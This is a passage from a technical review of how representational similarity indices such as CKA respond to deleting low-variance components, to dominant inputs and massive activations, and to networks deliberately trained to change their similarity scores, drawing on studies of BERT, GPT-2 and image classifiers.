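Converting the indices to angles does stretch small differences. Deleting a principal component with variance $L_k$ gives a CKA angle whose sine is $L_k/\sqrt{N}$, so for small components the angle grows in proportion to the variance instead of its square. The NBS angle has sine $\sqrt{L_k/T}$, which grows even faster when the variance is small.

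The arccosine is monotone, so a higher CKA score always corresponds to a smaller angle. Angular CKA therefore ranks pairs of networks by similarity in the same order as plain CKA, and it can't separate two groups of networks that plain CKA mixes up.

Ding and colleagues compare similarity scores against a seed baseline, the dissimilarity between networks that differ only in their random initialization. They count a change as detectable only if it produces a larger dissimilarity than this baseline. Suppose two seeds of the four-component network agree on the first two components and have unrelated coordinates of equal variance along the last two. Summing the noise formulas over those last two components gives the baseline.

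| | CKA | Angular CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds (baseline) | 0.904 | 0.718 | 0.800 | 0.590 |
| Last component deleted | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.936 |

The angular scores are lower in both rows, including the baseline, so a fall from 1 to 0.936 is not evidence of the deletion, which stays undetected in all four columns.

Ding and colleagues also grade indices by rank correlation, which measures whether pairs with larger dissimilarity also differ more in function. Taking the arccosine of an index doesn't change this grade, because it preserves the order of the dissimilarities. It does change the results of experiments like those of Cloos and colleagues, who adjust synthetic data to raise a score and record the score at which each component appears. Those recorded values would be different on the arccosine scale even if the data were the same.

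Averaging creates one small exception. The seed baseline is usually a mean over several pairs, and averaging the CKA scores before converting to an angle gives a different result from averaging the angles. Suppose two pairs of seeds have CKA scores of 0.90 and 0.99, which average 0.945. A change that leaves CKA at 0.95 then counts as undetectable. The corresponding angles are 0.451 and 0.142 radians, with a mean of 0.296. A CKA of 0.95 corresponds to 0.318 radians, which is above that mean, so the same change now counts as detectable. The results differ only because the averaging was done on a different scale, and the angles add no information about the networks. Comparing the change with each pair of seeds separately would remove the discrepancy.

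There are still good reasons to use angles. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, took the arccosine so that distances would obey the triangle inequality, which means that two networks close to a third can't be far from each other. Clustering and nearest-neighbour methods rely on that property. Williams and colleagues also observe that people often use similarity scores only to rank which pairs are more alike, and for that purpose the plain and angular versions are equivalent. Angles are also easier to print, since 0.9999 rounds to 1.00 at two decimal places while 0.990 rounds to 0.99.

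Switching from CKA to NBS, by contrast, can change the order in which deletions are ranked. In the layer with 150 tiny components, deleting the single 0.05 component gives a CKA of 0.996 and an NBS of 0.975, while deleting the 150 tiny ones gives a CKA of 0.9998 and an NBS of 0.92. The first deletion is therefore the larger change by CKA but the smaller by NBS, and no rescaling of one index could reproduce the other's order. Harvey and colleagues found that the two indices can differ by a factor of two or three on randomly generated matrices, and concluded that one shouldn't expect them to behave alike in practice.

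A different order is an improvement only if it tracks function better. NBS gives more weight to small components wherever they differ, and two seeds may well differ most in those components. This is why its baseline in the table above is 0.80, while CKA's is 0.904. Experiments on trained networks are needed to determine whether the gain in sensitivity outweighs the extra noise, since the formulas alone can't show this.

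## Experiments that delete low-variance components

The formulas give the score that remains after a deletion. Judging whether that score is too high also requires knowing how much function the network lost and how large the seed baseline is. Ding and colleagues measured both in 2021. They tested whether each index could distinguish representations that are essentially the same from ones that differ in important ways, and assessed its sensitivity and specificity. They were concerned that published indices gave conflicting results even on whether networks that differ only in random initialization learn similar representations. Such conflicts give researchers considerable freedom to influence their conclusions by choosing the index.

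### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues' best-known test uses BERT base, which has 12 layers of 768 neurons. They took one layer's activations on sentences from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then deleted principal components in order of increasing variance, comparing what was left with the original activations at each stage.

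To measure the damage, they trained a linear probe on the remaining activations to classify sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, a standard task called SST-2. With no components deleted, the probe on the last layer was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detectable once it produced a larger dissimilarity than the seed baseline, which is the average dissimilarity between networks with different random starts.

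| Index | Share of components deleted before detection | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

So CKA stayed within ordinary seed-to-seed variation while the probe lost 17 of the 30 points by which it had beaten guessing.

In the introduction to the same paper, Ding and colleagues make a stronger claim, that CKA fails to detect changes "in all but the top 10 principal components". This doesn't quite match the 97% figure, which is for BERT's last layer, where deleting 97% of the 768 components leaves 23. Leaving ten requires 758 deletions, or 98.7%, and 758 is one of the steps in the deletion schedule they list for a later experiment. They also tested the first layer, so "top 10" may describe that layer, or it may just be a round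 number; they don't explain it. The 97% figure is safer to quote because it comes with a named layer and a measured accuracy. The deletions are cumulative, so neither figure means that CKA responds to each of the top components and to none of the others.

The same numbers lend some support to the idea that variance tracks importance, since larger components mattered more to this probe on average. Removing the 422 smallest components lowered the probe's accuracy by 5 points, or about 1.2 points per hundred components. Removing the next 230 lowered it by another 5 points (2.2 per hundred), and removing the 92 after that lowered it by 7 (7.6 per hundred). The remaining 23 were enough to keep the probe 13 points above chance. But CKA discounts the small components too steeply, because those 744 together accounted for more than half of the probe's accuracy above chance.

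Even PWCCA, the most sensitive of the three, passed the baseline only after about 420 deletions. This test gives no evidence that any of these indices would detect the loss of one small component. That matters for the question about refusal or deception, where the concern is often a single direction.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

PWCCA did badly on the companion test of specificity. Ding and colleagues took five pairs of BERT base models with different pretraining seeds and compared every layer of one model with every layer of both. Two such models make very similar predictions on ordinary data, so a good index should find layer 7 of one similar to layer 7 of the other. PWCCA gave a greater dissimilarity between the two models' layer 7s than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model, including the first and the last.

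CKA did much better. It rated layer 7 of the other network as closer than layer 4 or layer 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance performed between the two, and could distinguish layers that were at least four or five apart.

Ding and colleagues criticize CKA for discounting small components, but their paper also gives the best reason to discount them. They suggest that random initialization adds noise mainly to unimportant components. This noise tends to persist from layer to layer within a network, but separately trained networks don't share it. CCA-based indices may put too much weight on those components.

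### Ranking networks by lost function

Both tests rest on intuitions about what should count as a large difference. Ding and colleagues therefore built a set of benchmarks that need no threshold. For each benchmark, they collected many representations and chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For every other representation, they recorded how far its accuracy fell below the reference's and its dissimilarity from the reference according to the index. They computed the rank correlation between these two measurements. A Spearman correlation of 1 would mean that the index ranks the representations exactly by their functional difference from the reference. They did not expect any index to reach 1, since one task captures only one kind of difference.

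| What varied | Measure of function | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT base | Probe, question answering (QNLI) | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer, BERT base | Probe, film reviews (SST-2) | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT base | Probe, film reviews (SST-2) | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT base | Model's accuracy on HANS | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
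| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT medium | Model's accuracy, antonym test | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT medium | Model's accuracy, numerical test | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| Training seed, image classifiers | Model's accuracy on corrupted images | 0.057 | 0.060 | – |

CKA led when the representations differed in depth, although Procrustes was close behind. The image classifiers gave a similar picture, with CKA at 0.507 and Procrustes at 0.485 for one probe task and almost level on the other. (PWCCA has no score there because neurons outnumbered inputs.)

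The deletion benchmark uses ten BERT base models, each at 14 stages of deletion, from no components deleted to 767. CKA ranked last when the results were averaged over layers 8 to 12. The gap was largest in layer 12, where Ding and colleagues report 0.766 for CKA, 0.932 for Procrustes and 0.955 for PWCCA. Plain mean CCA also scored higher than CKA in three of the five layers.

CKA's correlation of 0.751 is high for an index that can miss low-variance directions, probably because of the comparisons the benchmark includes. Within one network, CKA falls steadily as components are deleted, so it ranks the stages of deletion correctly even when its scores barely differ. Most of its ranking errors must therefore come from comparisons across seeds, where CKA can score an undamaged network from another seed as less similar to the reference than a badly damaged copy of the reference.

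The HANS row matters more than the probe results because it measures the models' own behaviour. HANS is a set of sentence pairs for detecting models that assume one sentence follows from another whenever the two share words. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on the relevant part of HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed all three indices on MNLI sentences, without any HANS examples, and each index still tracked the HANS differences to some extent. This is the closest their paper comes to the practical case, in which models differ in a behaviour that the comparison inputs don't trigger.

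On HANS, CKA does worse than Procrustes and PWCCA in the late layers. In layers 6 and 7 it matched or slightly beat them, with correlations of 0.641 and 0.658. In layer 12 it dropped to 0.192, while Procrustes had 0.465 and PWCCA 0.574. Ding and colleagues resampled the models to put confidence intervals on these gaps. For the Spearman correlations, the interval for Procrustes minus CKA excludes zero in layers 8 to 12 but reaches zero in layers 1 to 7. In the paper's main text, they claim more broadly that the differences between all pairs of indices are significant at most depths.

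No index was of much use on the hardest tests, so switching from CKA to Procrustes would not have helped. The antonym and numerical tests used 100 smaller BERT models, made from ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds for each. The image test used 100 classifiers and 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and added noise. The antonym correlations were weak but mostly positive, and the numerical and image correlations were close to zero. This may be partly because accuracy varied less across these models than it did on HANS.

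### Limits of the deletion test

Ding and colleagues deleted components in bulk. When 745 are removed at once, we can't tell whether the probe performed worse because a few important components were lost or because a pattern spread over hundreds was gradually lost. The thresholds also don't show how much variance the deleted components held in total, which could be a substantial share.

The probe is another weak point. The BERT model in this test was trained to predict words, not to judge film reviews. Probe accuracy measures what a new classifier could extract from the layer, which may differ from what the later layers use. A network can carry information that it never uses, and deleting it would lower probe accuracy without changing behaviour. The fall from 80% to 63% therefore shows that information was lost, but not whether the model's own word predictions got worse.

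The threshold also depends on how much the seeds differ, so the same index and damaged layer can have quite different thresholds when different networks supply the baseline. By the deletion formula, deleting components lowers CKA below a baseline score $c$ once their squared variances add up to more than a fraction $1 - c^2$ of $N$, the sum over all components. For example, if two seeds typically scored 0.90, the deleted components would need more than 19% of that sum. If the seeds scored 0.99, about 2% would be enough.

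The baseline matters when the two networks come from separate training runs, as a small language model and a large one always do. Someone who compares a network with an altered copy of itself doesn't need it, because they can treat any score below 1, even a CKA of 0.9999, as a sign of change. Even for separate runs, the baseline is an imperfect standard for "no important difference", since the HANS results show that changing the seed can alter behaviour a great deal. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their intuition about seeds needed refining, and an index scores higher on the rank correlations if it picks up functional differences between seeds.

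### Should an index ignore small components?

Some researchers dispute that CKA failed the deletion test. In *Normalized Space Alignment*, Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024) say that a good index should be robust to removing low-variance components and sensitive to removing high-variance ones. By that standard, the flat CKA curve through most of the deletions is the correct result.

Ding and colleagues test whether an index is sensitive to the deletion of *important* components, which they define by their effect on accuracy. Ebadulla and colleagues instead test for sensitivity to the deletion of *high-variance* components. The two standards agree about high-variance components that affect accuracy and low-variance components that don't, but they conflict over low-variance components that do.

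The variance standard has a reasonable case behind it. Kornblith and colleagues argued that separately trained networks reproduce their large components more reliably than their small ones, and PWCCA's trouble comparing networks trained from different seeds shows what can happen when an index gives small components too much weight. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe a related proposal that two representations sharing an identical set of columns should count as similar even if each also has some columns of random noise. If low-variance components were mostly noise, there would be little reason to object to the variance standard.

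Ebadulla and colleagues repeated the deletion test on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10 data. They compared CKA with two other indices. Representation topology divergence (RTD) compares the topology of two clouds of points at several scales. Their own index, normalized space alignment (NSA), compares the distances between inputs after scaling each network's activations to a common size. On average across the first and last layers, 99% of the components had to be deleted before CKA detected the change, compared with 96% for RTD and 90.25% for NSA.

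This repeats the finding about CKA on a different kind of network, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The results don't include accuracy after deletion, so we can't tell whether 99% was too late or 90.25% too early. A classifier with ten classes may well need only a handful of dimensions in its last layer, in which case a high CKA could have been correct for most of the deletions. The indices are also hard to compare with each other. Ebadulla and colleagues found that NSA gave the smallest dissimilarity between corresponding layers of networks with different seeds. A smaller baseline is easier to exceed, so NSA's lower threshold may be due partly to that baseline and partly to its response to deletion.

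There is also some tension in the paper's argument for NSA. The paper presents NSA's lower threshold as an advantage because it indicates more sensitivity to high-variance components. But NSA crosses the baseline with almost a tenth of the components still in place, so it has responded to the loss of smaller components than CKA did. If robustness to small components is desirable, one needs some measure of the network's function to decide how much robustness an index should have.

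### Noise in the tail

A control experiment in *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) shows how much noise CKA tolerates in low-variance components. Raju generated synthetic activations for 2,000 inputs and 512 neurons. The variance of each component fell off as a power of its rank, roughly as it does in the late layers of trained networks, and the top 34 components accounted for 90% of the total variance. Raju added random noise only to the other 478, at 14 strengths, and compared the noisy activations with the originals.

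CKA stayed above 0.999 at noise levels up to 0.01 and above 0.99 at a noise level of 0.05. It fell below 0.95 only at 0.20. Raju also computed the rank correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances, which fell below 0.95 at a lower noise level, 0.10. With noise of 1.0 or more, both measures approached zero.

Those noise levels mean little by themselves, but one can translate them with the formulas of the previous section. Adding independent noise of variance $\nu$ to the tail components leaves the numerator of CKA almost unchanged and raises one of the norms, so

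$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{N + \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{tail}} \left[(L_k+\nu)^2 - L_k^2\right]}}$$

With Raju's power law ($L_k$ proportional to $k^{-1.5}$), CKA falls to 0.95 only when the added noise has about three times the total variance of the original representation. The noise is spread over 478 directions, and squaring makes each direction's contribution small. Replacing all 478 components with noise of equal variance would destroy all the information in them, but CKA would stay above 0.999.

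Raju's data had no task attached, so the experiment can't show that anything useful was lost, but it does show that the variance standard is very permissive. An index that meets this standard in the way CKA does will miss a tenth of the variance, whatever that tenth contains. In a companion test on synthetic data with a steeper spectrum, Raju deleted only the largest component, and CKA fell to 0.273, close to the 0.276 that the deletion formula predicts.

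### Damage to a model's own predictions

The dispute would be easier to settle if we measured how a network behaves after its small components are removed. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) offers indirect evidence by comparing image classifiers before and after pruning, which removes a share of a network's weights. CKA often stayed above 0.8 with 40% of the weights removed, while accuracy fell much more steeply, especially in two Transformer models, ViT and DeiT. The paper concludes that the core structure of a representation is more resilient than accuracy. An equally good explanation is that CKA depends on the large components, while much of the damage from pruning was to smaller ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because pruning changes components of every size, and without a seed baseline it is hard to say whether 0.8 is high.

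*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) is about compressing language models and doesn't compute CKA, but one of its experiments tests how deleting low-variance components affects a model's output. The experiment uses GPT-2, an early language model with 768 neurons per layer. After block 3 (the fourth of 12, counting from zero), 2 of the 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance. Salfati kept only the largest principal components of the activations in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

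The last column of the table, calculated from the deletion formula, gives the lowest CKA possible with these variance shares when the discarded components are removed from a single layer.

| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | CKA with the intact layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 1 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | above 0.999999 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | above 0.99999 |
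| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | above 0.999 |

The bound is tight because the two large components dominate everything else. If they hold 90% of the variance between them, the sum of squared shares is at least 0.405. With eight dimensions kept, the third to eighth components hold about 5%, so no discarded component can have more than about 0.8%, and the squares of the discarded shares sum to at most 0.0004. (This takes Salfati's rounded percentages at face value and assumes that the activations were centred.)

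Deleting the lowest-variance components, which together held 0.1% of the variance, tripled GPT-2's perplexity. CKA would stay high after this deletion, and by the standard of Ebadulla and colleagues it should. That standard seems hard to justify for comparing language models, since the deletion makes the model much worse at predicting text.

Salfati projected the activations at several blocks, so errors could accumulate from one block to the next, and the perplexities overstate the effect of a single projection. Projection also gives later blocks inputs unlike those in training. Salfati finds elsewhere in the study that such shifts are themselves damaging, so some of the rise in perplexity may come from the shift rather than from lost information. The study has a single author, who works at a company, and it covers two models and one dataset, with only 16 text samples for most evaluations.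 I trust the direction of the result more than the exact figures. Like Ding and colleagues, Salfati removed components in bulk.

The evidence for the title's broader claim is weaker. In Mistral 7B, a larger language model with 4,096 neurons per layer, Salfati compared the 128 directions of greatest variance in a middle block with the 128 that best predict the final block's output. The two sets overlapped by only 4%, about as much as two random sets of 128 directions would. But Salfati found the predictive directions by running CCA on 8,192 calibration tokens, or two per neuron. With so few tokens, CCA finds high correlations almost anywhere, and a penalty on large weights only partly fixes this.

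Salfati also added small amounts of noise along each principal component of the activations and found that the model's predictions were about equally sensitive to all of them. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by this sensitivity, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform and variance is concentrated, importance under this definition is concentrated too, with 90% of it in the two largest dimensions. The perplexity table is better evidence than Salfati's argument, and it contradicts the idea that variance times average sensitivity measures what the model needs.

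Low variance is not a reliable sign that a component is noise. In BERT, the components that CKA was insensitive to accounted for more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, and in GPT-2 a thousandth of the variance made the difference between a perplexity of 47 and one of 145. Ebadulla and colleagues are right that an index should not be sensitive to noise, and PWCCA's results with different seeds show the problem with an index that is. But leaving out a small component is justified only if the component does nothing, which variance alone can't establish.

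## Harmless changes that move the score

CKA can also make the opposite error, giving a low score to two networks that function alike, as it did with the toy networks A and B. This error also comes from squaring the variances, which lets one very large component determine the score, whether or not it is useful. Moving only some of the points is enough to create such a component.

### Shifting a subset of the inputs

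Let $S$ be a subset of the inputs that contains a fraction $\rho$ of them. Leave the activations for $S$ alone, shift those for every other input by a distance $c$ in a direction $v$, and compare the result with the original. Davari and colleagues proved that as $c$ grows without limit,

$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{R}$$

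Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the original, centred activations over $S$, and $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of an input's activations. $R$ is again the participation ratio. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $v$, so the limit is the same for every direction.

The product of the first two factors is the fraction of the original variance that lies between the two groups, so the limit is low if the groups had similar means before the shift. As $c$ grows, one component comes to hold nearly all the variance of the shifted activations, and the inputs' coordinates along it take only two values, one per group. The table of inner products then depends on little except which inputs belong to the same group, so CKA is low if that grouping explained little of the original table.

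The next layer may be unaffected by all this. Each of its neurons takes the inner product of a weight vector $w$ with the activations, and for a shifted input that gives

$$w\cdot(x + cv) = w\cdot x + c\,(w\cdot v)$$

If $w$ is orthogonal to $v$, the last term is zero however large $c$ is. An output layer for ten classes has only ten weight vectors, so a 500-neuron layer before it has at least 490 dimensions in which shifts don't affect the output. The theorem applies to any activations, but the shift is harmless only in some networks. A hidden layer followed by an equally wide one may have no dimension in which shifts have no effect. Most Transformers rescale each token's activations by their overall size before using them, so a large shift in an unused direction would still shrink the activations in every other direction.

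A single input can be enough. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, the participation ratio is 25, and $S$ is one input of typical length. The three factors are 1/9,999, 1 and 5, so CKA tends to about 0.0005 even though 9,999 of the inputs have kept their positions relative to one another. (Centring removes any shift that all inputs share, so moving all the inputs but one is equivalent to moving that one the other way.)

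The theorem doesn't give the distance required. If the groups' means were nearly equal and the activations varied little along $v$, the CKA formula gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + R\left(\rho(1-\rho)\,c^2/\ell^2\right)^2}}, \qquad \ell^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

A single input has to move about 59 times the typical length $\ell$ to halve the score in this example, but a random tenth of the inputs has to move only about twice that length.

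Davari and colleagues first tested the effect on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a unit cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a second cube whose centre was 1.1 away along the first axis. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. The structure within each cube stayed intact, but CKA fell below 0.2. For this data the theorem gives a limit of about 0.11, and by the CKA formula a shift of about 11 is enough to bring the score down to 0.2. That shift isn't extreme, since a typical point is already about 9 from the centre of its own cube.

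A nonlinear kernel helped only when it was so narrow that only close neighbours counted much, and Kornblith and colleagues had found CKA much less informative with a kernel that narrow. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, ran a similar test with two clusters. CKA fell as the clusters moved apart, even with a narrower kernel, while two variants built on nearest neighbours settled at a higher, constant value. But ordinary CKA ranked best when Islam and colleagues applied the ReSi benchmark to language models, so an index that fails the cluster test can still perform well on trained networks.

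The second test by Davari and colleagues includes a task, so it better answers the objection that the distance between two clusters is a real feature of a representation and an index ought to respond to it. They recorded the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 image classifier on 10,000 images and fitted hyperplanes that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved a whole class in a direction that crossed none of the hyperplanes. CKA quickly fell to almost 0, though one linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image had the same effect, but only over a much longer distance.

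Davari and colleagues made these shifts by hand. They say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that some of the transformations are "not necessarily encountered in many applications". How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether ordinary training produces such shifts.

### Images that dominate a layer

Researchers often summarise a network with a CKA map, a grid of the scores between every pair of its layers. The maps of very wide or deep image classifiers show a block of many consecutive layers that score close to 1 with each other. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) traced the block to a dominant first principal component that these layers share. Removing that component greatly weakened the block.

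Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) showed in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* that the component comes from a small group of images, whose coordinates along it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed. In the first network, a plain blue square produced even larger activations than the photographs did, while a plain white square produced much smaller ones. Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison eliminated the block in all three training runs examined, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them.

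When one component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the inputs' coordinates along the two dominant components. Layers within the same block share their dominant images, so the cosine is close to 1. Networks trained from different seeds can have different dominant images, which makes the cosine low. This is a naturally occurring version of the subset shift, and it can make two networks with the same architecture and training data score as highly dissimilar because one responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones.

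Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the networks needed this component by adding a training penalty whenever the first component held more than 20% of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared and accuracy didn't suffer. It rose slightly on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, and when training data were scarce. Representations from different seeds also became more similar. This is good evidence that a network can do without the component, but weaker evidence that networks that have it don't use it. They warn that the penalty may have had other effects. They mostly studied large networks trained on small datasets, and left language models to later work.

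### Very large activations in language models

Some inputs also dominate in language models, where a few activations, called massive activations, are far larger than the rest. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) defines them, as is common, as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. They occur in a few fixed dimensions, mostly on the first token and on tokens with little meaning such as full stops, according to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their onset to one layer, after which the first token's activations point in almost the same direction for every input.

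Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. In the middle layers of six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the length of the start token's activation vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They proved that if this vector has squared length $M$ and the other tokens' squared lengths sum to $Q$, the largest component holds at least $M/(M+Q)$ of the total squared length. If the start token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 511 others, this minimum share is 99.95%, and centring hardly changes it.

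They also removed the cause in LLaMA3 8B by deleting one early contribution to the start token. The entropy of the layer's components, which is near zero when one component dominates, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

The size of the effect depends on the model and probably on the tokens. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, and models of this kind needed only one or two components to account for 50% to 90% of the variance in their middle layers. Llama-3-8B peaked at 30 to 40 and needed hundreds of components. This seems to conflict with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who found enormous activations at Llama's start token. The results probably differ because *Model Internal Sleuthing* measured words from a corpus, which wouldn't include the start token that Llama places before them. If so, whether a CKA comparison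 of Llama models has a dominant input may depend on whether the researcher keeps each text's start token.

Massive activations often raise the CKA score, whereas dominant images can lower it. Two image classifiers may have different dominant images, but most language models have their largest activations on the same start token, so their tables of inner products agree on the largest entries.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, attribute a CKA of 0.99 between middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B to a few neurons with massive activations. The two models scored 24.5 and 82.9 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In the five models they surveyed, the largest neuron's average activation was 32 to 83 times the median neuron's. Removing the top 1% of neurons changed the CKA map, and the best match for the last layer then scored only 0.38. The removal also cut the average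 cosine between the models' activations, after projection into a common space, from 0.88 to 0.29.

The gap in mathematics scores doesn't by itself show that 0.99 is wrong. The models could have similar middle layers and differ later on, and only the smaller one is a base model with no assistant training. But similarity in early layers is poor evidence of similar ability even without massive activations. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of three image classifiers, one trained normally, one trained on random labels and one untrained, though probes showed that their features weren't equally useful.

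A large component that both networks share also makes CKA much less sensitive to smaller components, even those that would otherwise count as large. In the four-component layer of "The mathematics of the blind spot", deleting the component with half the variance lowered CKA to 0.58. If the layer also had a start-token component with nine times the variance of the other four combined, the same deletion would lower CKA only to 0.998.

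Some researchers now remove the outliers before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models respond to altered inputs, drops the five highest-variance dimensions and cites Davari and colleagues as the reason. This is sensible for studying the other dimensions, but the outliers may matter too. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an experiment that gave small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers. Massive activations appeared again inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that they have a function.

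Yang and colleagues found something similar when they trained the small Qwen model to match the large one's activations and output probabilities. Leaving the massive dimensions out of the activation target lowered the MATH-500 score from 55.57 to 45.25. Removing outliers before computing CKA may therefore remove something the models use, and the CKA score then depends on the next-largest components.

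### Training a network to change its score

Dominant images and massive activations arise on their own, but Davari and colleagues also tested what happens when someone deliberately manipulates CKA. They trained an existing network further with two objectives: keeping its outputs close to the original ones and moving its CKA map towards a chosen target. They gave the first objective more weight whenever validation accuracy fell too far.

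| Network | Target for the CKA map | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | First and last layers similar | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Small convolutional network | All layers similar | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Small convolutional network | All layers dissimilar | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Vision Transformer | All layers similar | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Vision Transformer | All layers dissimilar | 88.7% | 85.2% |
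| ResNet-34, double width | Map of the normal-width network | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-34, four times the width | Map of the normal-width network | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-34, five times the width | Map of the normal-width network | 93.7% | 93.2% |

They could even make the map resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. The small network's average accuracy on corrupted images, which it hadn't seen in training, also changed little, from 66.0% to between 65.5% and 66.0%. Some manipulations reduced accuracy more. Making all layers of the Transformer dissimilar lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points, and with a nonlinear kernel, the same target lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by up to 4.2 points.

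Wide ResNets normally have the blocks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, but after this training the wide networks' CKA maps looked nearly identical to a narrow network's. So a map without blocks doesn't show that a network is narrow, and a wide network can be accurate without the blocks.

Davari and colleagues trained against the index without specifying how the activations should change. In the network whose layers had all become similar, part of one class had moved far away from everything else in the last hidden layer, so the training had apparently produced the subset shift. If the same inputs lie far from the rest in every layer, all the layers share a dominant component and score close to 1 with each other, as in Nguyen and colleagues' blocks.

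These experiments show that CKA can change a lot while accuracy barely changes. They don't show how often networks get misleading scores when nobody is optimizing for one, and the dominant images are much better evidence of that. The optimized networks matter more when a researcher can't check how a model was trained, as with downloaded open-source models, where Davari and colleagues urge particular caution.

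Training can also raise a similarity measure without bringing the improvement it was supposed to indicate. In another of Yang and colleagues' runs, the small Qwen model was trained only to match the large model's activations, layer by layer. Its MATH-500 score rose from 25.4 to 46.2 within ten steps and then fell to 11.3. The cosine similarity it was trained to increase kept rising after the peak, from 0.97 to 0.98. CKA, a different measure, also did not track ability in the paper. With massive dimensions removed, a student that scored 58.95 had a last-layer CKA of 0.546 with its teacher, lower than the 0.570 of a student that scored 53.40.

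In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) trained networks to decode imagined movements from recordings of brain activity, which differ a great deal from person to person. They added a reward for high CKA between different people's representations, hoping to increase agreement across people on which movements are similar. Training raised CKA within the training batches, but on held-out data average agreement, measured as a rank correlation, fell from 0.153 without the reward to 0.135 with the strongest version.

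Notaro and colleagues also estimated a ceiling, the agreement that the reliability of the data would allow. The gap between agreement and ceiling shrank by 0.057, which could be mistaken for a success, but it shrank because the ceiling fell by 0.074. The result is weak evidence of harm, since agreement fell only slightly and the estimates varied widely between seeds. Decoding accuracy was also low throughout, at 0.248 without the reward and 0.236 with the strongest version, compared with 0.20 for guessing. But the study gives no sign that the higher CKA carried over to new data.

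## Tests on data and networks with known content

Researchers don't know in advance what BERT and GPT-2 have learned, so when they delete a component they can only infer what the similarity score missed. Another approach is to build data solely to score well against a target, then check what the data contain. Cloos and colleagues did this with recordings from monkeys' brains as the target.

### Turning noise into a high score

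Cloos and colleagues started with a reference dataset that had one row for each combination of experimental condition and moment, and one column per neuron. They filled a second table of the same shape with Gaussian random numbers. Because the indices are differentiable, the team could calculate how a small change to any entry would alter the score. They used Adam, a standard gradient method, to adjust all the entries repeatedly to raise the score until it reached a fixed value near 1. Davari and colleagues had reshaped a trained network's CKA map in a similar way, but they also had to preserve the network's accuracy, whereas Cloos and colleagues optimized only the score.

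Along the way, they measured how well a linear combination of the synthetic data's columns could predict the inputs' coordinates along each principal component of the reference. They also trained a probe to read a task variable, such as the direction of the monkey's reach, from the synthetic data.

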